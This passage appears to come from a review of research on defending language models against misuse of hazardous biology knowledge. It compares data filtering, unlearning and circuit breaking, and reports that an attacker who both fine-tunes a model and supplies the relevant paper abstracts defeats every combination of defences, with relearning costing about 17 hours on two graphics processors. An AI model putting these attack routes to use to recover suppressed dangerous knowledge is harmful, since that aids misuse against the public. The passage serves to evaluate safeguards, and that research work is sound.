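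Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented this, because it disrupts how a model processes such text wherever it comes from. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

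These results strongly support the view that unlearning suppresses knowledge without removing it. They don't show whether minor components or the alignment gap better explains why suppression fails, and both explanations could be right, since one describes activations and the other describes weights. Rosati and colleagues' theorem gives another reason why a developer can't rely on slowing relearning, even if they choose well where to make the change.

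Even if the knowledge were removed completely, a model could learn it again from new training, because it would still be able to learn. The 10,000-step attack on the filtered models took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues note that a few thousand more steps would cost little. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and collecting truly dangerous material would take more expertise. Filtering is therefore most effective against attackers who don't already have that material.
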